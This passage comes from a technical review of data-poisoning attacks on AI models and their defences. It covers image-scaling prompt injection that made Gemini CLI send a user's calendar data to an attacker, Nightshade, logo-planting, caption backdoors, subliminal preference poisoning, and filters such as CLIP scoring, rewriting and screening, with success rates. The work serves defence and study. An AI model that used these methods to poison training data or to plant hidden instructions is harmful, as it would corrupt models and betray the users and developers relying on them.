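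Kim and colleagues object that a new scaling method may not be compatible with existing systems, and that repair can lower picture quality. Compatibility matters less to a developer who is training a new model and can use the safer method from the start. Quiring and colleagues found only a small loss of quality in their tests. A more serious limitation is that prevention doesn't alert the developer to the attack. The altered picture stays in the dataset, where it can still affect another developer who shrinks it with a weaker method.

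Reviewers can also look at the shrunken copies instead of the original pictures. The copies must come from the same software and settings as the training data, because a different resizing method might not reveal the hidden picture. A developer can ensure this by shrinking each picture once and using the stored copy for both review and training. A reviewer would easily see a hidden wolf at 224 pixels, but could still overlook a small black square.

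Whether a library is safe depends on the scaling method and the version. In the 2019 versions of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow that Quiring and colleagues examined, area scaling was safe in all three, as were Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods. Nearest-neighbour scaling was unsafe in all three, and the bilinear and bicubic methods of OpenCV and TensorFlow were unsafe at high scaling ratios.

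By default, PyTorch used Pillow's bilinear scaling, which was safe, while Caffe and TensorFlow used unsafe bilinear versions. Pillow on its own defaulted to nearest-neighbour. The 2023 detection benchmark still treated the same methods as vulnerable, but defaults can change with any release. Developers can test their installed version by changing single pixels in a large picture and checking whether the shrunken copy changes.

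### Instructions hidden from users

Researchers have also used image scaling to attack finished AI products, by hiding instructions in images instead of poisoning training data. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures whose dark areas turn red when the pictures are shrunk, which makes black text readable. When a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It did not ask for confirmation because the default settings for Zapier, a connected service, approved every action.

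Similar attacks worked on Gemini's website, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on Android and Genspark, another company's product. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture, so they could not see what the model received. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the shrunken version. It also recommends requiring confirmation before sensitive actions, which would help against hidden instructions of any kind. A talk with the same title, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), extended the work to audio processing and dithering, which imitates colours with patterns of dots.

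*Chameleon* (2025) presents an automated attack that repeatedly adjusts an image in response to the target model's answers. It succeeded in 84.5% of cases, compared with 32.1% for images that stayed the same.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a different effect in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They had an image generator work the letters of an instruction into busy textures, such as leaves or woven fabric. Shrinking the picture blurs the texture and makes the letters easier to read. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 pixels a side but did after shrinking. Across 300 pictures and four commercial models, the average success rate was 59% at 64 pixels, 18% at 128 and 7% at 224. When web-browsing agents came across the pictures, about 4% changed their behaviour. The researchers did not claim that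 people would miss the text at full size.

Scaling methods that use every pixel probably won't stop this attack, because the letters are large shapes rather than isolated pixels. General-purpose changes to the input gave little protection in the tests. A detector that checks whether a picture is consistent across several sizes lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attacker had one round to adapt. It rejected none of the clean pictures.

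## Can poisoned image-caption pairs pass CLIP-score filters?

The CLIP score is often the main check on datasets too large for people to review. An attacker who buys an expired domain can avoid this check by swapping the image after scoring, but other attackers have to plant image-caption pairs that score well.

### How the filter works

CLIP has one neural network that turns a picture x into an embedding and another that does the same for a text t. Training moves matching pairs closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The CLIP score is

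score(x, t) = cos(embedding of x, embedding of t)

Developers filter by CLIP score in two ways. Some set a fixed threshold, so whether a pair passes depends only on its own score. For example, LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion pairs, includes only English pairs that scored above 0.28. Others rank all the pairs and keep the top-scoring share, so whether a pair passes also depends on the other pairs' scores.

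For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues tried keeping different shares of the pairs and found that about the top 30% by CLIP score worked best. A model trained on that share of their largest pool classified 76.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for LAION-2B's rule. Keeping a random 30% gave worse models than using the whole pool, so the score does pick out useful pairs. DataComp's final recipe did better still by adding its check on what the picture shows.

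Both rules use CLIP models published by OpenAI, and Gadre and colleagues released the score of every pair in their pool. An attacker can therefore score poisoned pairs before posting them and see how they would rank.

### Why a wrong caption fails

The simplest way to make an image generator draw cats when users ask for dogs is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tried this on four image generators in *Nightshade*. With 1,000 mismatched pairs in the training data, the models drew the wrong thing more than 90% of the time.

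However, a picture of a cat with a dog's caption gets a low score. The researchers tested a filter that, like CLIP, scores how well a text fits a picture. It caught 89% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs from LAION. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 9,000 pairs to get 1,000 through. Since 11% of the poisoned pairs and 90% of the clean pairs pass, the enrichment factor is 0.11/0.90, or about 0.12, so the filter cuts the poison's share of the data to roughly an eighth of what it was.

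The test differs from a real pipeline because LAION's pairs had already passed a similar filter. A top-30% cut on a raw pool removes far more pairs, but many of those are themselves badly matched. Shan and colleagues did not measure how mismatched poison would rank in such a pool.

### Nightshade: a matching caption and altered pixels

Nightshade, the tool the paper is named after, passes the filter by keeping each picture matched to its caption. Researchers at the University of Chicago made it for artists and companies who want to deter developers from training on their work without permission.

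To poison the word "dog", the software starts with real pictures of dogs and captions that focus on the dog. It also has an open image generator produce pictures of cats. It then makes a small change δ to each dog picture x that solves

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(cat picture)), with δ too small for people to notice

An image generator uses a feature extractor, F, to turn pictures into numerical features. In a poisoned pair, a person still sees a dog with a suitable caption, but the features F produces are close to those of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pairs learns to draw a cat for the word "dog".

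The team tested 121 concepts, such as everyday objects and art styles. It trained one model from scratch on a million pairs and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pairs each. About 100 poisoned pairs were enough to attack a concept in any of the four models, and with 50 the attack worked 70% to 80% of the time. When the attacker prepared the pictures with a different model from the one under attack, 200 pairs still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

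The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pairs each, the model produced poor images even for untargeted prompts. The 25,000 poisoned pairs were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, a proportion that no single artist could reach on the open web.

The figure of 100 also depends on the training sets being small. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pairs needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pairs about the same concept, averaging 2% of them. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, a poisoned word such as "dog" is common in clean data, so each clean picture of a dog weakens the attack.

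About 0.1% of the 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic relate to dragons and 3.3% to portraits. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned pictures for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". A developer who updates an existing model on a small batch of new data is more exposed. At the same 0.1% rate, a batch of 100,000 pairs would contain only about 100 related to dragons, so an attacker could match that number with 100 poisoned pairs.

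### How Nightshade did against a filter

Shan and colleagues ran the same alignment filter on Nightshade's images. It caught 47% of them while again flagging 10% of clean pairs. Removing the flagged pairs lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%.

The filter did better than this small drop suggests, flagging poisoned pairs almost five times as often as clean ones. The enrichment factor was 0.53/0.90, or about 0.6. But the researchers had planted 300 pairs per concept, so about 159 remained, still more than enough for the attack. An attacker who planted only 100 would have had about 53 left, and the attack works less reliably with that few. The team did not report results for a stricter cutoff. A stricter cutoff would also discard more ordinary pairs, and it would affect some subjects more than others, since captions with words such as "lesbian" already pass CLIP filters less often.

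The researchers suggest that the filter misses so many poisoned images because alignment models and image generators use different features. An alignment model matches images to descriptions, so it relies on broad content. An image generator has to reproduce the image, so its encoder keeps the fine detail, which is where Nightshade makes its changes.

### Logos that no caption mentions

An attacker can advertise a brand without changing what a word means. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi et al., 2025) showed that an image generator will learn to add a logo to its pictures if the logo appears repeatedly in the training images, even if no caption mentions it.

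The attack software uses an image generator to find a place where the logo looks natural, such as a backpack or a chair, and redraws only that spot in the style of the picture. The caption stays the same and still describes the picture correctly.

Inserting logos this way changed the CLIP score by an average of 0.008. With a filter threshold of 0.28, a change that small matters only for pairs already close to the cut-off. Jang and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily pass the filter by choosing pictures with high scores, but they didn't run a filter to test this. Their comparison also suggests that the score is a poor detector of logos in general, because even logos pasted crudely at random places changed it by only 0.010 to 0.015.

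Blending the logo into the picture matters more when a person or a stronger model examines it. The researchers showed people a mix of 25 altered and 25 original pictures, warned them that some had been manipulated, and asked which were suitable for training. People rejected few of the pictures with blended logos but easily spotted pasted ones. GPT-4o, given the same task, rejected slightly more of the blended pictures than people did, but not many more than the number of originals it wrongly rejected. The choice of pictures favoured the attacker, because the researchers had chosen detailed scenes and dropped those in which the logo looked out of place.

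Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned SDXL on two datasets, one of 3,000 pictures generated with Midjourney and one of 78 tarot cards. The table shows how often the logo appeared in new pictures when the prompt didn't mention one.

| Training pictures with the logo | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

These rates come from detection software. When people checked the pictures that it had counted as successes, they confirmed 85%.

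An attacker can't put a logo on a quarter of the pictures on the web, so the attack suits someone who publishes a small, attractive dataset for others to fine-tune on. Those users may not filter by CLIP score at all. The attack needs far less poisoned data if the logo is tied to certain words. With the logo only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the data made it appear in 48.5% of new backpack pictures, and poisoning 1% made it appear in 8.5%.

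### Captions that carry the attack

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks a CLIP model itself through the captions and leaves the pictures unchanged. The attacker picks a photograph and posts it with many captions about something else, so that the trained model assigns the photograph to the wrong category.

Earlier attacks of this kind reused any caption that mentioned the wrong category. Yao and colleagues select captions whose other details also fit that category, such as kitchen cabinets for a refrigerator, and use a model to generate more. They trained CLIP models on a million pairs and attacked 24 photographs with 35 captions each. The attack succeeded for 23, compared with 15 for an earlier method.

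They also planted a backdoor for image search by adding a phrase to the captions of boat pictures. When a search for something else ended in that phrase, the top result was a picture of a boat 98.7% of the time.

The poisoned captions read well, with a perplexity of 409 compared with 755 for the original web captions. A filter that selects for predictable text would therefore be more likely to keep the poisoned captions than the originals. A defence that examines only the text detected about 3% of the captions with the trigger phrase.

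None of these tests used a CLIP-score filter, and the attack would probably do badly against one. Its captions may sound natural, but they describe something that is not in the picture, as did the crude poison that Shan and colleagues' filter caught 89% of the time. At that rate, about four of the 35 captions for each photograph would remain, which might still do some harm. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier targeted attacks that needed only 0.0001% of the training data, or one pair in a million.

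Filtering by CLIP score also requires an already trained CLIP model. If that model was trained on poisoned pairs, it could give high scores to new pairs with the same mismatch, and the filter would let them into the next dataset.

### Different scoring models, new captions and cleaned pictures

A developer could score pairs with a private model. This would hinder an attacker who tunes pairs to OpenAI's CLIP, although none of these papers tests such an attack. It would do less against Nightshade or Silent Branding, whose captions accurately describe the pictures. Against Nightshade, Shan and colleagues suggest a scoring model that responds to the same fine detail as the image generator. They left this for future work, so its detection rate and how much clean data it would discard are unknown.

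Another option is to replace every caption with one written by a model. This should work against mismatched pairs, because a captioning model would describe a cat as a cat. But it hardly helped against Nightshade, whose success rate fell by less than 6% when all the captions were rewritten with BLIP, a captioning model. BLIP usually described the altered images of dogs as dogs, which restored the link between the word and the images that the attacker wanted.

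Recaptioning the images would remove ToxicTextCLIP's poison entirely, since all of it is in the text. It might also weaken Silent Branding if the captioning model mentioned the logo, because the generator could then learn to draw the logo only when prompted for it. These are inferences from how the attacks work, and neither paper reports testing them.

Shan and colleagues also tested other ways to detect Nightshade's poisoned images. Flagging images on which a clean model makes large errors caught 47% of the poison, at the same 10% false-alarm rate. Flagging images with unusual gradients caught less than 32%. Counting how often each concept appears did not work either, because the counts vary so much between random samples of clean data that 300 extra images seldom stand out.

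Purification keeps a picture but alters its pixels to try to destroy the attacker's changes. A developer might enlarge the picture with software that redraws its fine detail, or add noise and then remove it. Ordinary resizing might have a similar effect. None of the defences in the Nightshade paper works this way.

LightShed is a trained model designed to suppress a picture's content, bring out the pattern that a protection tool has added, and reconstruct that pattern so that software can remove it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it to pictures treated with Nightshade, with Glaze (a related tool from the same Chicago group), and with both. A developer who used such a model on a web-scale dataset would have to run it on every picture, and an attacker could respond by changing the pattern.

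To detect Silent Branding, Jang and colleagues propose examining pictures in groups, because a logo that looks innocent in one picture becomes suspicious when it appears in several. GPT-4o often detected the repeated logo when shown several pictures together, and after finding the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones. They give examples but no detection rate, and consider the method too expensive for large datasets. The method would also have to distinguish planted logos from those of popular brands, which appear in many ordinary photographs.

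### Giving each picture a different caption during training

Some defences against mismatched captions work during training instead of before it. RoCLIP compares each picture with a pool of captions from other pairs and trains on the closest one, which breaks the link between the picture and the attacker's caption. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set, and matches pictures with captions only in the safe set.

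Zhang, Gao and colleagues refined the pool method in a system called OTCCLIP. They argue that comparing one embedding of the whole picture with one of the whole caption misses small inconsistencies. OTCCLIP compares each patch u of the picture with each token v of the caption and computes

cost = minimum over T of Σ T(u, v) × (1 − similarity(u, v))

T specifies how much of each patch is assigned to each token, and every patch and token must be used. A low cost means the parts of the image and caption fit together well. Each image gets the lowest-cost caption from a pool of 10,000. In practice, the software adds a term to the formula to make it faster to solve.

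The table shows how often an attacker succeeded in making a model misclassify a chosen picture.

| Training data | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 68.75% | 43.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Visual Genome | 75% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0% |
| A million pairs from Conceptual Captions | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each test had only 16 target pictures. OTCCLIP also reduced four kinds of backdoor to 0.3% or less.

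OTCCLIP didn't make the models worse. Without further training, the protected model averaged 13.1% accuracy on ten image classification tests, compared with 10.4% for an undefended one. Both models are very weak, so the result may not hold for one trained on billions of pairs. SafeCLIP can waste a lot of data. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that it classed more than 70% of the clean pairs as risky when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. OTCCLIP avoids that loss but needs extra computation for every comparison, which they acknowledge could be a problem for large datasets.

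A defence that works against one set of poisoned captions may not work against better ones. On data from Conceptual Captions, Yao and colleagues found that ToxicTextCLIP succeeded 71% of the time against RoCLIP and 64% against SafeCLIP, compared with 33% and 25% for the earlier method. ToxicTextCLIP still succeeded 75% of the time after the trained model was fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs, a defence called CleanCLIP. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test OTCCLIP against ToxicTextCLIP or Nightshade. OTCCLIP would probably do little against Nightshade, because the best caption for a picture that looks like a dog is one about a dog.

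### Nightshade outside the laboratory

Nightshade's makers released it as a free program, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The downloads don't show how many treated pictures reached a training set, or whether those pictures made any commercial model worse. The published tests used models from 2023 or earlier. The effect can persist through some retraining. A version of Stable Diffusion V2 trained on 500 poisoned pairs still produced the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

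Jang and colleagues had less success with the method when they tried it for their own purpose. If all the poisoned pictures imitated one cat, the model kept drawing that cat, whatever scene the prompt described. If the poisoned pictures imitated many different cats, the attack either failed or made the model's pictures much worse. Worse pictures would still suit an artist who wants to deter scraping. The paper gives examples of these results but no success rates.

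The Chicago group's Glaze tool protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune a model on a few of the artist's pictures. According to the Glaze website, version 2.1 includes changes "to resist a new attack". This update doesn't show that Nightshade resists purification.

Shan and colleagues also argue that better filters would still give artists what they want, since a developer who learns to recognise and drop pictures altered with Nightshade keeps the artists' work out of the training data. Purification is a greater threat to artists, because a developer who can remove the added pattern can train on the picture.

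## Which defences work across the whole pipeline?

Testing a single filter can give a misleading picture of what the whole pipeline keeps. For example, DCLM's quality classifier accepted far more of Poison Fountain's faulty text than the full DCLM pipeline did. A developer has to send test documents through every stage to find out how exposed a corpus is.

### Measuring what survives

Graf and colleagues did this for comments with HalfLife, which multiplies the chances of getting through each stage. A developer could extend their method to other attacks:

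1. Copy a sample of raw crawled pages and note each page's site, language and type.
2. Insert harmless documents that imitate several attacks, such as comments, whole pages, paragraphs that styling hides, and near-copies of existing articles. Give each one a marker.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the copy with the settings of the real corpus, and count the markers after each stage, separately for each source.
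4. Run the pipeline on the same pages without the insertions, to see which losses the insertions caused.
5. Delete the copy, so that nothing from the test reaches a model.

A random code is an easy marker to search for, but it changes the text that the filters score, and a pipeline that rewrites its text would probably delete it. An invented fact in ordinary words, such as the height of a tower in a nonexistent town, looks more like real poison but is harder to find after rewriting.

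The counts show where losses occur and whether they are related to the poison. In HalfLife, the heuristic and language filters removed 88% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction, mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. If a developer loosened the language filter to collect more languages, more planted comments would also get through, and repeating the test would show how many. The test can also detect attacks on deduplication if the developer counts the original articles that disappear when near-copies are present.

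Small tests can make a pipeline look safer than it is. If none of 1,000 marked documents survives, the true survival rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who planted 83,000 pages would get 250 of them through. Measuring a survival rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 documents for each source.

There is some evidence that test documents behave like real ones. Zhang and colleagues generated text with the tarpit Nepenthes and compared it to Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had archived. FineWeb's pipeline kept about 6% of the generated pages and 3.0% of the archived ones. C4's kept 3.6% of the generated pages and 6.1% of the archived ones, and DCLM's kept 2.0% and 5.9%. These differences are only a few percentage points, but a developer who relied on the generated pages would have underestimated survival in DCLM by a factor of about three.

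Survival testing misses any attack the tester did not think of. Like HalfLife, it starts from archived pages, so it leaves out spam filters and the timing of crawls. It also does not measure whether the surviving documents would change a model.

### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This is meant to improve quality, but it also removes some kinds of poison.

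Graf and colleagues tested four kinds of poisoned text against paraphrasing. They inserted each kind into at least 257 documents that had already passed the quality filters, split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked whether the part that mattered to the attacker was still there.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survived |
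|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. A good paraphrase can therefore drop gibberish, repeated sentences and meaningless trigger strings. A false claim is part of the meaning, so the paraphrasing model usually restates it.

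Rewriting was less protective than the third row suggests. It usually removed the trigger but left 70.0% of the harmful answers. Without the trigger, a model is unlikely to learn a backdoor, but it could still learn to answer harmful requests in general. Testers would notice that more easily than a backdoor, because they would not need to know a secret phrase.

Rewriting also changed the format of the poison. Only 34.3% of the documents with company claims kept both the claim and its question-and-answer layout. This may weaken the attack, since unlabelled poison persisted less through instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' largest model. They did not test this by training a model on the rewritten text.

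The number of comments an attacker must post depends heavily on the type of poison. If nobody rewrites the text, getting 250 comments into Dolma 3 takes about 6,300 posted comments. With rewriting, an attacker would need about 9,700 to spread a claim and more than 500,000 to plant gibberish, even if gibberish passed the earlier filters as often as fluent text does.

Rewriting pages before the quality classifier scores them can help an attacker. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style rewriting raises a page's score with several classifiers, so a rewritten false claim could pass a threshold that the original would have failed to meet. A developer can avoid this by scoring the original text. Rewriting gives no protection if the developer also trains on the originals, and it requires running a language model on every page.

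### Checking what a document claims or does

Rewriting leaves false claims in place, and none of the filters described so far reliably detects them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the content itself by verifying the software that code refers to, program behaviour, and factual claims.

Of these checks, looking up names to see whether the software exists takes the fewest resources, but an audit of Poison Fountain found that its code refers to missing software less often than ordinary code does. The more common faults were misuse of a real function, in 57.9% of the audited programs, and broken logic, in 56.7%.

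Finding such faults generally means running the program and comparing its output with the correct result. A test that saved a record and read it back would expose the program that saves an empty value whenever it has real data. But somebody has to write that test, and many code samples on the web are fragments that can't run without other files. The developer also has to run the code on an isolated machine, in case it is malicious.

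Fact-checking has a similar gap. Of the audited text documents, 41.8% stated a false fact, which a fact-checker might catch with a reference work, but 62.7% had broken logic, which a fact-checker would have to find by following the whole argument. No reference work can settle a claim that Boeing's planes are better than Airbus's, because it is partly a matter of opinion.

A language model could in principle make all these judgements, but the six that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed poorly with the human annotators. Even a much more accurate model would discard mostly clean text, because poisoned documents are so rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and the model flags 80% of poisoned documents and 5% of clean ones. Only about one in 600 of the flagged documents would be poisoned. A developer with plenty of text might accept losing 5% of it, but there would be too many flagged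 documents to review by hand.

Model judges may work better on whole sites than on single documents, since three of the six models estimated the share of faulty documents about correctly. A developer could have a model grade a sample of pages from each site and flag sites with unusually many errors. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would work only if the model found far fewer errors on ordinary sites.

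### Giving some sources more weight

Judging a source can also catch poison that no search for known examples would find, such as Poison Fountain's ever-changing text. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures instead, because Reddit users had named all three sites whose output the team traced to Common Crawl.

A blocklist made from such posts would still have missed most of the material, because the two undisclosed sites belonging to iocaine's developer held 88.5% of the generated documents that the team found in Common Crawl.

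A developer could instead give less weight to every site without an established reputation. This makes attacks from new websites harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker who posts comments on established ones. It also removes a lot of honest text, especially in languages where established sites supply little of the text. Suppose they supply 80% of the text in English but 20% of the text in a language with few speakers, and the developer keeps only a tenth of the text from other sites. The developer then keeps 82% of the English text and 28% of the text in the smaller language.

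The smaller language may also need the protection more, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of its text. Setting the weights separately for each language would preserve more text but also make the few established sites in the smaller language more valuable targets.

Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise against relying on lists of trusted sites. Their joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for crawled data and recommends looking for agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

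This rule would exclude anything that only one site has published, which includes most personal writing and much of the text in smaller languages. Deduplication also removes the copies that have to be counted, so the developer would have to count them first. Domains are cheap, so an attacker can publish the same pair on many of them, and the count is meaningful only if the developer can tell whether the sites are independent.

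### Poison that a judge can't see

All these checks rely on somebody being able to recognise the poison, given enough time and knowledge. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that may be unrecognisable even then.

In one study of fine-tuning, a language model wrote new, short answers to the instructions in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. The model was told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers then removed every answer in which keyword rules or another model detected the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, but models trained on them often named the target when asked for a favourite country, president or religion. Models trained on answers written without that direction rarely did. The effect also occurred when the model that wrote the answers and the model trained on them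 came from different companies.

The researchers tried 11 defences on the data. In one, they told GPT-5.1-mini how the attack worked and what its target was, then used it as a judge to filter the data. It removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about the rate at which such defences flagged clean data. The same kind of judge had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. In another defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the defended data and, for comparison, after removing a random 10% of the data.

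| Target | Random cut | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be chance. Paraphrasing sometimes had more than the marginal effect that Draganov and colleagues describe. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

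The judge's poor result is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, with an explanation of the attack, to remove suspicious answers when they made the dataset, so the judge was looking for poison it had already passed once. A different judge might have found more. But a classifier trained directly on samples of the poison also did badly. It sorted answers into five groups with about 30% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%, and filtering with it stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

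These results may not hold for pretraining. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker on the open web could hardly supply 40% of a corpus. The poison also consisted of a model's answers to instructions, which never went through a web pipeline. Finally, the student models had already finished pretraining, and the researchers suggest that the attack may rely on associations between wording and subjects that models learn at that stage. If so, a model at the start of pretraining would not yet have them.

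Developers who fine-tune on a complete dataset from one supplier face the greatest danger. For them, Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data comes from and testing the model after training. When the researchers asked poisoned models direct questions, a judge noticed something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the researchers had tied the poisoned model's preference to a trigger.

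### Screening the finished dataset

A developer can also screen a dataset after curation, just before training. This check can catch poison introduced at any earlier stage, but how well it works depends on the kind of poison.

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a detector for poisoned images in curated datasets. A large pretrained model turns each image into an embedding, which a simple classifier uses to label the image normal or poisoned. The best version made no mistakes on a test of 1,000 images, half of them altered, even when its classifier was trained on only 100.

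But the altered pictures contained a standard kind of noise designed to fool a trained classifier. The noise cut one classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%, although this doesn't show that training on such pictures would plant anything in a model. A detector trained to spot this noise might well miss a natural-looking logo or a false caption.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a broader test on 19 sets of image-caption pairs poisoned in different ways. Its method, which uses relationships between examples across the dataset, caught 98.4% of the poisoned pairs on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Filtering by CLIP score caught 36.5% of the poisoned pairs. Wrongly flagging 5.4% of DataComp's final set of 1.4 billion pairs would mean discarding about 76 million clean ones.

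Screening has done worse on natural-looking text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for three detectors of unusual text, each set to flag 2% of the examples, on poison that looks like ordinary instructions and answers. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poison, although flagging examples at random would have caught about 2% of it. The poison was apparently no more unusual than the rest of the data.

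For fine-tuning data from several suppliers, the two-selector method from the utility-hijacking study is an alternative that doesn't depend on recognising harmful text.

### What official guidance asks for

The agencies behind *AI Data Security* recommend anomaly detection and filtering before every training run, but they concede that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor". Most of their firmer advice is about record-keeping:

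- **Provenance.** Developers should keep a signed record of where data came from and of every later change, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- **Integrity.** They should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop to investigate if the check fails.
- **Altered copies.** They should store a permanently resized or cropped picture as a new entry. This would also let reviewers see the version that the model trains on.
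- **Evidence.** Dataset and model providers should ideally describe their filters and supply test results showing that they work.

Signatures and hashes protect data only after someone has collected it. If a page was already poisoned when the crawler fetched it, a valid signature shows only that the page hasn't changed since then. The agencies recognise this problem for crawled data, which has no trusted original to compare with. They advise organisations that can't examine such data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Few small developers could follow that advice and still train a language model from scratch.

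Later evidence weakens one of the agencies' recommendations, which is to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the agencies made it, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in a large corpus as in a small one. Extra clean data may still help against poison that contradicts it, such as false facts.

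The request for evidence is more useful, though the agencies don't specify a test. Survival rates for poisoned data at each stage and from each source would be a good start, especially if the provider also reported how much clean data the filters removed.

Later guidance covers more of the supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published in March 2026, treats data as one of five components to secure, alongside models, software, infrastructure and outside services. NCSC-NZ warns that third-party datasets may already be compromised, and tells buyers to use the listed risks when setting requirements for vendors.

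In November 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), its guide to attacks on machine learning. The draft defines common terms for attacks and defences, which NIST intends as a basis for later standards and practical guides. It is open for comment until 18 December.
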